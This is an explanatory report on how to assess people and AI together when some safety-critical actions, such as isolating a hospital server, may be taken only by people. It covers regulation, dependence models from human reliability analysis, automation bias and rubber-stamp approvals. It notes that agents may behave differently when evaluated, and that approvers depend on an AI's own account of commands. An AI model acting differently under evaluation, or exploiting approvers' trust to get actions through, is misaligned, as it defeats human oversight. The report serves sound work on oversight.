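# Assessing people and AI together when some safety-critical actions are reserved for people

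## Actions reserved for people in safety-critical work

Organisations whose mistakes can injure people or interrupt essential services now use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect problems, diagnose them and recommend a response. Many still allow only people to take certain actions, such as disconnecting a server, clearing a passenger's bag or switching a power line. The risk then depends on the AI, the person, and how each changes what the other does.

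In a hypothetical case, a hospital relies on a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The SOC's monitoring software raises an alert because the server that holds the wards' medication records has begun sending data to an unfamiliar address outside the hospital. An AI system gathers the logs, compares them with earlier attacks, concludes that an intruder has probably taken control of the server, and recommends isolating it, which means cutting its network connections. Hospital policy allows only the duty analyst to do that. If the AI is right and she refuses, the intruder may reach other machines. But the AI could be wrong, perhaps because the data is going to a backup service that the hospital started using that week. If she then agrees to isolate the server, nurses needlessly lose access to the medication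 records during a shift.

### Terms

Isolating the server is a reserved action, meaning one that law, policy or system design allows only a person to take or authorise. The AI, the analyst, the screen on which she reads its findings and the procedures she follows make up a human-AI system, which an assessor treats as one unit. Joint performance is how well that system does the task, measured by outcomes. For the hospital, the outcomes are attacks stopped, attacks missed, healthy servers cut off, and the time each response took. A model-only evaluation tests the AI's outputs with no person acting on them. For example, a tester might give the AI several hundred old alerts whose causes are now known and count how often it recommends the right response.

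Researchers often write about "human-AI teams" instead, but the phrase covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams in them into five types. In one paper, a person and an AI used facial recognition to admit staff to a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type apply to another. During screening, they dropped 111 of 252 papers because the papers used the phrase for any system with a human and an AI, without describing the set-up further.

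One of Hughes and Habli's categories does fit the hospital. It is sequential interdependence, in which one member must act before another can. The AI has to report before the analyst has anything to decide, which gives it a good deal of influence over an action it is not allowed to take.

### Three forms of reservation

In the strictest form, the person carries out the reserved action. The analyst opens the network console and enters the isolation command herself, because the AI has no permission to send it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends enforcing such limits in the software tools themselves. According to its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), preventing an AI agent (an AI that plans and takes steps on its own) from calling a tool is more robust than instructing it not to. Even then, the AI has chosen which of the night's alerts the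 analyst sees, in what order, how urgent each one looks and which log entries she reads first. It has also named the server to isolate. If it confused two machines with similar names, she will enter the command correctly but isolate the wrong server.

With authorisation, by contrast, the AI prepares the command, the person agrees, and the AI executes it. The AI therefore controls the description of the action as well as the action itself. IMDA presents a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project or for that command. For complicated commands, the agent adds an explanation in plain language. For example, when it asks to back up a database,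 it says that the backup will not change the original.

Such explanations help, and IMDA advises against overwhelming approvers with long logs. But a person who cannot read the command relies on the AI's account of it. Permanent approvals create a separate problem because the user consents to later uses she has not yet seen. To address this, Tencent requires fresh approval when a suspicious-looking command resembles one the user has already allowed.

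An organisation can also let the AI work alone and have a person take over when it stops. The hospital's AI might isolate ordinary office laptops by itself but hand the incident to the analyst as soon as a clinical server is involved or the evidence is unclear. Every action after that is reserved for the analyst. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber agencies recommend that agents default to stopping and escalating to human reviewers in uncertain situations.

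Under takeover, the AI controls whether the person hears of the problem at all. Most current agents run on large language models, which generate text. The same agencies say that developers typically train these models to produce outputs like those that people rate highly, rather than to recognise when a question lies outside their knowledge. An agent that does not detect its own uncertainty will not stop. When one does stop, the analyst has to take over a half-finished response at a moment she did not choose, with some machines already offline.

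A single SOC may use all three forms: the analyst isolates clinical servers by hand, authorises the isolation of office servers, and takes over from the AI on laptops. Common scales of autonomy can blur these differences. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from "agent proposes, human operates" to "agent operates, human observes". The levels differ mainly in how often a person steps in, which may be at every action, at significant steps, only at critical steps or failures, or not until a later audit. The first level is labelled "human operates", but IMDA describes the human as reviewing and approving each action, which is authorisation. An assessor therefore needs to know who sends the command, whatever the level is called.

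### Who reserves actions, and why

Legislators and regulators reserve some actions for people, and an organisation's own management reserves many more. Engineers also reserve actions, sometimes without much discussion, when they decide which permissions an AI account receives. Users may add their own limits. IMDA gives the example of a person who wants to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

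The most common reason to reserve an action for a person is that it can't be undone. IMDA lists permanent deletion of data, outgoing messages and payments among the actions that should wait for a person. But an action that is easy to reverse can still have irreversible consequences. In the hospital server example, a technician can reconnect the server in minutes, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient who missed a dose in the meantime. The decision to reserve an action should therefore depend on whether its consequences are reversible, and should also take into account the consequences of waiting.

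Legal responsibility is another reason to reserve actions for people. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no makes the usual argument that a person must answer for the decision because no one can hold an AI system legally or morally responsible. It also warns that this person may be held responsible without any real means of control.

The analyst can also draw on knowledge the AI lacks, for example by telephoning the ward or remembering an email about the new backup service. According to Digi.no, the case for human involvement assumes that people judge context and notice anomalies better than current AI does. That assumption needs checking for each job. IMDA cites users who have an AI write software from plain-language requests and may lack the engineering knowledge to review the result. Reserving approval for such users adds little real review.

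Some organisations reserve actions simply because nobody has tested the AI well enough. In the Australian Signals Directorate document, the six agencies write that current evaluation methods for agents only partly capture the conditions of real use, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. They advise organisations to assume, until the methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. When an organisation asks whether a reservation is still justified, good test results can weaken this reason for it but not the argument from legal responsibility.

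### What the rules require

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026. They are the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. They recommend that agents get human approval before executing any high-impact action. They ask for checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, and give system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also recommend quarantining requests to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved them.

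Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, system designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and they must not delegate that decision to the AI. They should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The guidance has no fixed list of reserved actions, so two hospitals could both follow it and reserve different ones. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so an organisation that lets an agent investigate attacks on clinical servers is already near the limit of what they recommend, or beyond it.

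American nuclear law is older and binding. Under section 50.54(i) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in a 2009 copy from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a plant's licence holder may let only licensed operators and senior operators handle the controls. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, defines controls as the mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away). This is the strictest form of reservation, because a person must operate the controls directly.

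The Commission kept the principle when it wrote new rules for new reactor types. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the resulting Part 53 as an optional route to a licence that leaves the existing ones in place. Its section 53.740, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the ban on manipulation by unlicensed people almost word for word. Other paragraphs of the section show how finely a regulator can divide the work:

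- In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a senior operator or a "generally licensed" operator must approve the step first. That is authorisation.
- A plant may adjust its output to follow demand on the grid if something can immediately refuse demands that would threaten safe operation. An operator can be that safeguard, and so can an automated control system or an automatic protection system.

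The code also sets different qualifications for different situations. eCFR's *General exemptions* allows a trainee without a licence to handle the controls under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. At "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, roughly those that can limit an accident without an operator's help, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* gives staff in the relevant posts a general licence with the job. The Commission seems to have relaxed the qualification where less depends on the person, while still reserving the actions for people.

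Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Digi.no's summary, the Act presupposes that people can intervene, understand the system's limitations and override its result. A power to override is weaker than reserving an action for people, because the AI may proceed if nobody overrides it. The article reserves an action for people in only one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must as a rule confirm a match before anyone acts on it. None of these requirements applies yet, because an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

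Singapore chose to issue guidance, and its minister for digital development launched the framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Like the six agencies, IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a database outside its normal work. If the supervisors are unreachable, IMDA advises that the system deny the action by default. That is usually sensible for a payment, but for the hospital server it would leave a possible intruder connected until a supervisor could be reached.

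### A person present and a person who reduces risk

An organisation can satisfy most of these provisions by showing that a qualified person was present and had the power to say no. This doesn't show that she made the outcome safer. She may approve the AI's mistakes, refuse its correct recommendations, or take so long to approve them that an attack spreads.

IMDA goes further than the other bodies by asking organisations to audit their human oversight. Its framework proposes tracking how often people reject or modify the AI's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A short response time may point to fatigue or to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, despite contrary evidence. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

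Override rates and approval times are easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose that the hospital's AI makes 100 recommendations in a month and two of them are wrong. An analyst who catches both errors and makes none of her own has an override rate of two per cent, so in an audit she would look nearly identical to an analyst who approves everything. Approval speed is also ambiguous, because an expert may recognise a sound recommendation in seconds. To tell the analysts apart, the hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong, and routine records often do not contain that information.

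The Digi.no piece argues that Norway should require organisations to document control itself, not merely its presence. In the SOC, a log entry with the analyst's name and the time of her approval documents presence. To document control, the organisation would have to show that fewer intruders get through, or that fewer healthy servers are taken offline, than if the AI had acted alone.

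## Why a model's score does not give the system's risk

When an AI needs a person's approval to act, its wrong proposals cause harm only if she lets them through. The share of wrong proposals that she lets through is the wrong approval rate, and the harm depends on it as much as on the AI:

harm rate = rate of wrong AI proposals × wrong approval rate

A model-only evaluation measures how often the AI is wrong but gives no information about the wrong approval rate.

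### A better model in a worse system

Suppose the hospital's AI makes 1,000 recommendations to isolate a server. (This and all later figures about the hospital are illustrative.) Of these recommendations, 5% are wrong, and the analysts approve 30% of the wrong ones. The harm rate is 5% × 30% = 1.5%, or 15 healthy servers cut off.

The hospital then installs a new model that is wrong only two per cent of the time. After months of good advice, the analysts check less and approve 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The harm rate is 2% × 90% = 1.8%, or 18 healthy servers. The AI's accuracy has risen from 95 to 98 per cent, but the hospital cuts off three more healthy servers than before. The new system would have done less harm than the old one only if the analysts had approved fewer than 75 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

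Part of such a rise can occur even if the analysts check as carefully as ever. Suppose that 30 of the old model's 50 mistakes were obvious and the analysts approved three of them, while the other 20 were subtle and they approved 12. If the new model makes only the 20 subtle mistakes, the same analysts will again approve 12. Their wrong approval rate has doubled to 60 per cent, but the harm rate has fallen to 1.2 per cent. Harm would rise above its old level only if the analysts started approving subtle mistakes they used to catch. An assessor who sees a higher wrong approval rate should therefore check which mistakes the AI still makes before blaming the people.

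The system's risk also includes wrong rejections. When an analyst refuses a correct recommendation, an intruder stays connected. The rate of this harm is the rate of correct recommendations multiplied by the wrong rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the analyst refuses. If the analysts refused four per cent of the old model's 950 correct recommendations, they left intruders connected 38 times. If they refuse one per cent of the new model's 980, they will leave intruders connected about ten times. The new system would then do slightly more harm to healthy servers but leave far fewer intruders connected. The hospital can't say which system is safer until it has decided how bad each outcome is.

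### Accuracy and the best teammate

In the example above, the better model causes more harm because people relax. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) that the most accurate AI may not make the best team even when the person is perfectly rational. In their model, the person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. She gains one point for a correct decision, loses β points for a wrong one, and loses λ points for the effort of solving a case herself. She solves cases correctly with probability a and trusts the AI's stated confidence, p.

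Accepting then earns her p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving the case earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting pays at least as well whenever

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person never errs, a wrong final answer loses one point and working out a case herself loses half a point, she should accept the AI's answer only when its confidence is at least 75 per cent. She works out every case below that threshold herself, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result. A developer could give up some accuracy there in exchange for more answers that are both confident and correct.

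Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial data sets and four real ones about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained some classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) for accuracy and others for the team's expected payoff. On the hospital data, the simpler type of classifier was 0.4 percentage points less accurate when they trained it for the team's payoff, but that payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

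However, expected payoff gives extra credit for confidence in the correct answer. When the researchers scored only whether each decision was right or wrong, the payoff on the same data fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It fell on all four real data sets, with both types of classifier, and rose only on artificial data. The study also had no human participants. It shows that higher accuracy does not always mean better team performance, but it is weak evidence that developers can improve team performance by giving up accuracy.

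*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, describes another way a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. If the AI relies on evidence the person already has, and she treats its conclusion as new evidence, she counts the same facts twice. The hospital's analyst might suspect an attack because of the unfamiliar address, then become nearly certain because the AI agrees, even though it relied on the same address. A stronger AI gives her more evidence to double-count. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone.

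More capable models do not necessarily overlap more with people, though. Of the two older language models to which the researchers applied their framework, GPT-4o was more capable but overlapped less with the human participants than the small Llama-3.1-8b. But the participants did not make full use of GPT-4o, which was more accurate alone than with them.

### Two chances to catch a hazard

Detection differs from approval because the AI and the person can both look for the same hazard. If the AI misses an attack, the analyst may still find it. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this point to criticise the practice of judging a model unsafe when its accuracy is below a fixed threshold. Radpour mainly criticises LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. Its creators concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories,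 partly because none exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at identifying hazards.

Radpour replies that safety engineers judge a layer of protection by what it adds to the other layers. An AI does not get tired or stop noticing a danger after months of routine, so it may catch what a tired researcher overlooks. If the researcher catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, both miss 20% × 30% = 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. If the researcher catches only half on a night shift, both miss 15%.

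This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI has missed it, and that the researcher heeds every hazard the AI catches. Radpour notes that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts and that the most dangerous situation arises when people defer to wrong outputs, but the projected figures leave out both effects. Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Those studies measured people and AI together, so they are better evidence of a benefit than the product of two separate scores, but they don't show that the errors were independent.

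Without the two assumptions, the share of hazards that the system misses is

P(AI misses) × P(person misses | AI missed) + P(AI catches) × P(person ignores it | AI caught)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that the hospital's analyst alone would miss 20 per cent of attacks and the AI misses 30 per cent, as in Radpour's example. She misses 60 per cent of the attacks that the AI misses, and ignores the warning for 5 per cent of the attacks that it catches. The system misses 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or 21.5 per cent, so the hospital would have caught more attacks without the AI.

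An analyst can be more likely to miss what the AI misses for two quite different reasons. Some attacks are hard for anyone to spot, so she would often have missed them anyway. The AI's silence can also lead her to search less. To separate these effects, the hospital needs to know how she does on the same cases without the AI. For 1,000 attacks, the results might be:

| | Attacks | Missed by analyst alone | Missed by analyst with AI |
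|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| AI caught | 700 | 80 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 215 |

The AI's warnings help her catch 45 attacks that she would otherwise have missed, but when it gives no warning, she searches less carefully and misses 60 that she would otherwise have caught. If she had searched as carefully as before, she would have missed only 120 of the attacks that the AI missed, and the system would have missed 155 in total. The AI would still have helped, though less than if the two had not found the same attacks difficult. The AI's own score is 70 per cent whether or not she searches less carefully.

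*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for default judgments, which are court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. Reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. Some assisted reviewers followed wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had got wrong, and people with the AI generally did better than either people or the AI alone. But the AI was better than the unassisted reviewers on every requirement. The hospital's analyst is better than her AI, so relying on it is more likely to make her judgments worse.

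Radpour gives misses more weight than false alarms, and describes false alarms mostly as "operational friction". That may be right for an AI that only reminds a chemist to check for static electricity. But at the hospital, a false alarm can lead to a wrong approval, and then nurses lose the medication records.

### How engineers grade dependence

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem long before AI, because they often count on one person to catch another's mistake. They estimate how often people will fail at a task using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out one of the most widely used of these methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

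Swain and Guttmann call two events dependent if the outcome of one changes the probability of the other. They give the example of an operator who must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, where either valve is enough to keep the system working. The operator forgets to reopen a given valve once in 100 times. If the two errors were independent, both valves would stay closed once in 10,000 times. But if an operator who forgets one valve always forgets the other, both will stay closed once in 100 times, so assuming independence makes the system look 100 times safer than it is.

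To avoid such mistakes, a person using THERP chooses one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second task fails if the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) restate the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, with k as the probability that the second task would fail on its own. For the hospital, k is 20 per cent, the share of attacks that its analyst misses without the AI. The last column again uses the assumption that she ignores five per cent of the AI's warnings.

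| Level of dependence | Formula | Analyst misses, given that the AI missed | System misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 9.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 10.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31.4% | 12.9% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 21.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 33.5% |

High dependence gives the 60 per cent used earlier. The AI does harm at high and complete dependence and helps at every lower level. However, if the analyst is so tired that she would miss half of all attacks alone, the AI helps her even under complete dependence, because with it she misses 33.5 per cent.

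Choosing a level of dependence takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to consider how close the tasks are in time and place, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people are in training and status. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who checks a sum by adding the same column in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up reduces it to low, though the person may still misread a badly written figure twice. An accounting firm that receives a plausible but false list of expenses can't detect the error, because it depends completely on what the customer supplied.

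An analyst who reads only the AI's summary is in much the same position as the accounting firm. If the summary leaves out the log entry that reveals the attack, she can't find it, however careful she is. She has a real chance of finding it if she opens the original logs, although the AI may still have influenced where she looks.

Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain dependence by mindset in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on a related method from Idaho National Laboratory. People who have misunderstood a situation keep acting on that misunderstanding until new information changes their minds. A new alarm, a colleague's question or even a short break can be enough, but more time or a different crew may not help if everyone shares the same assumption. New information also has no effect if people explain it away. Calling the team that runs the backups could therefore help the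 hospital's analyst more than rereading the AI's report.

Whaley and Kelly warn against assuming dependence between tasks too readily. Swain and Guttmann worked with small steps, such as turning neighbouring switches, where dependence is normal. Whaley and Kelly consider it the exception between larger tasks, and they want risk assessors to find a specific reason for it. An AI that gives the analyst a finished diagnosis seems to provide such a reason, because her decision starts from the AI's account of the situation. The reason is much weaker if she investigates without seeing that diagnosis.

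The levels are uncertain. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the numbers, and engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann described their values as interim and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. The formulas for the levels between zero and complete move the failure probability part of the way from k to 100 per cent: 5 per cent of the way for low dependence, about 14 for moderate and 50 for high. In the hospital example, the AI starts to do harm at about 44 per cent of the way, between the moderate and high levels. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher level when in doubt, which here would make the AI seem harmful when the moderate level would make it seem helpful.

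Measurement is a better way to settle the question, and Yang and Park derive a formula for it. If the first task failed w times and the second also failed in m of those cases, the degree of dependence is

(m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

In the hospital example, the AI missed 300 attacks and the analyst missed 180 of those, so the degree is (180 − 60) / 240, or 50 per cent. Yang and Park applied the formula to students who raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power. Across eight pairs of actions, they found degrees from about 20 to 100 per cent. The individual estimates are very rough, because each came from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the researchers had to assume a value for k because they could not measure it. Still, the wide spread suggests that an assessor should not use the degree of dependence from one task for another.

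All of these methods were made for pairs of human tasks, so applying them to an AI followed by a person extends them beyond their original use. It also hides whether one failure caused the other directly or both had a common cause, a distinction that matters more for AI. Swain and Guttmann recognised both possibilities but did not try to separate them in practice. An organisation needs to separate them when deciding whether to show analysts the AI's output. Withholding the output prevents analysts from becoming less careful when the AI raises no alert, but it doesn't make difficult attacks easier to see.

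A newer method at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is closer to what such an organisation needs. Its users identify how one failure changes the circumstances of the next task, work out which parts of that task it affects, and then calculate the new probability of failure, rather than picking a general level of dependence. At the hospital, an AI that misses an attack may also have moved the alert to the bottom of the queue and left the important log entries unmarked. The assessor can examine each of those changes separately.

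### When testing the model alone is enough

An organisation can sometimes show that a risk is acceptable without measuring what people do. An assessor can assume that the analyst approves every proposal, which gives the highest possible rate of harm from wrong ones. With the hospital's new model, at most 20 in 1,000 recommendations would then cut off a healthy server. If the hospital can tolerate that rate, it doesn't need to test the analysts for this particular risk.

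The same reasoning can't show which of two systems is safer. The upper limit was 50 healthy servers for the old model and is 20 for the new one, although the analysts actually cut off 15 with the old and 18 with the new. The limit is also valid only under certain conditions:

- The test cases must resemble the real ones. An attacker who learns how to mislead the AI can push its error rate far above the tested one.
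- The AI's wrong proposals must be the only source of wrong actions. If the analyst types the isolation command herself, she can enter the wrong server even when the AI named the right one.
- The organisation must be able to tolerate the errors when they come together. Twenty wrong isolations spread over a year are an inconvenience, but 20 in one night could stop several wards from working.

The limit also does not cover correct proposals that the person refuses or approves too late. Even a perfect AI cannot help against an intruder if the analyst rejects all its recommendations. To limit that harm, the hospital has to know how well its analysts would cope without the AI and how much time they lose by considering its advice.

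A model-only evaluation gives no useful upper limit on the share of hazards the system will miss. In the example, the AI misses 30 per cent of attacks, but the system could miss more because the analyst can also ignore correct warnings, and the AI's score doesn't measure how often she does this. Even a firm limit of 30 per cent would not show that the AI was safe to introduce, because the analyst alone missed only 20 per cent. When the AI gives no warning, its silence can lead her to miss attacks she would otherwise have caught, and only a test with people can show how often that happens.

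The hospital could prevent the absence of an AI warning from influencing the analyst by having her record her own findings before she sees the AI's. It could then test her and the AI separately on the same attacks and count the attacks both missed. It would still have to find out how often she dismisses a correct warning after seeing the AI's findings. This also takes more of her time, since she has to search every case herself.

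The AI's score matters more when no person is also watching for attacks. On the hospital's office laptops, the analyst hears of an attack only when the AI stops and hands it over, so the system misses every attack that the AI misses. A miss rate of 30 per cent on laptops would be reason enough to reject the arrangement without testing any analysts. If the AI scored well, assessors would still not know what the analyst does with the attacks that reach her.

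## How people judge what an AI prepares for them

By the time the hospital's analyst decides whether to isolate a server, the AI has chosen the alert, gathered the evidence and written a recommendation. She can check that evidence herself or rely on the AI's account of it. Her rate of wrong approvals depends on each of these steps and on how often the AI has been right before.

### Which cases reach the person

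An AI that works alone until it stops to ask a person determines which cases that person judges. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on such stops in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it detects some of its own uncertainty. In about 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before an action. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments, and a count of stops can't include the times when it carried on but should have stopped.

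People were also less involved in harder work. Anthropic looked at single actions, such as running a command, that agents took in software built by its customers. In the simplest tasks, 87 per cent of these actions had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex tasks. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly labelled them as having human involvement, so both figures may be too high. One likely reason for the gap is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

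A person who sees little of the work is less aware of the situation when she has to act. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American research review, lists several causes. People monitor a system poorly when they trust it, the system may show them little of what it is doing, and they are less engaged when they aren't doing the work themselves. The review also describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when nothing goes wrong but makes failures harder to recover from. Leaving part of the task to the person reduces the problem but generally doesn't remove it.

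Skitka and colleagues measured one consequence in a 1999 flight simulation. Some participants had an automated aid that was supposed to warn them of problems but occasionally failed to, and others had no aid. According to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), participants with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems when it gave no warning, while those without it missed three per cent. With three per cent as k in Yang and Park's formula, the degree of dependence is (41 − 3) / (100 − 3), or 39 per cent, which is closer to THERP's high level than to its moderate one. However, missed problems are only an indirect measure of awareness, because participants may have known the general state of the flight without looking at the right instrument.

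The National Academies expect AI to cause the least trouble when it helps people understand a situation, and the most when it handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. The hospital's analyst is therefore likely to know least about the office laptops, where the AI works alone until it hands over an incident.

### The AI's account of the case

Once a case reaches the analyst, the AI's report influences what she looks for. If it begins with "probable intruder", she may read an unfamiliar address as further proof and never think of the new backup service. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when the analyst isolates a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag.

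*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made an estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the revision moved the estimate across the 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI. Correct advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, although final estimates made under it seemed to be further from the truth.

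The researchers report an automation bias rate of about seven per cent (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so this differs from the wrong approval rate. The experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the hospital's analyst usually reads the AI's conclusion first.

People also reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which the AI sometimes contradicted their first answer. Automation bias rates were 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both, participants rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Training staff only to distrust the AI could therefore make the more common error worse.

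The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all gave experts tasks from their own field. The hospital's analysts may therefore do better than the online workers, at least at first.

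### Whether the person checks for herself

People are complacent when they check a system too little because they rely on it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises their review, people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under mental load.

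The effort a correction takes can also affect whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected wrong ones less often when a correction took extra effort. Many approval screens make refusing take more effort than approving. If the analyst can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse, approving is easier even when she has doubts.

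Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. According to the summary of research in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For the hospital's analyst, a link to the original log entry may therefore be more useful than three fluent paragraphs about the intruder's likely intentions. She can check the AI's claim against the entry, while the paragraphs only give her more of the AI's account.

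Over-reliance also falls when people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, as the hospital's analyst would if she recorded her own findings first. Related evidence comes from health care, where Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of people working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. That comparison favours keeping the person's own assessment in the process, though it does not isolate the value of deciding first.

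### After many correct proposals

Checking less after a run of good advice can be sensible, because careful checks prevent fewer errors when the AI makes fewer. But people's attention can fall further than the error rate justifies. This can happen even if nobody decides to check less, because people become worse at noticing rare signals during long monitoring, a decline called loss of vigilance. Norman Mackworth studied it from 1948 to 1950 and, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, found that detection fell steeply within the first half hour.

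Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with seeded cases, which are cases with a known correct answer placed among the others. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of the agent's requests for permission displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86.4 per cent wrongly approved it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about five per cent after 50 or more requests.

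Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different testers. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so real users may well be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful for a wrong approval rate of 86 per cent to be reassuring. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automatic classifier.

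The same classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. If their errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. Testers judged the commands without the classifier's help, so their errors probably overlapped because some commands were hard for both to judge, rather than because testers relied on the classifier. The test did not compare how often testers and the classifier would wrongly block safe commands.

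### Approval behaviour as people gain experience

Seeded tests last a few hours at most, while the analyst may work with the same AI for years. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, completing 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in each person's early period to 36.8 per cent in the late period. When they pooled the reviews and grouped them into tenths by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent.

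The rise does not seem to be explained by reviewers becoming more lenient in general. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, though the latest months had few reviews. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of agents' code reviews, found no clear trend in the approval of human code. The agents' changes did not become smaller either.

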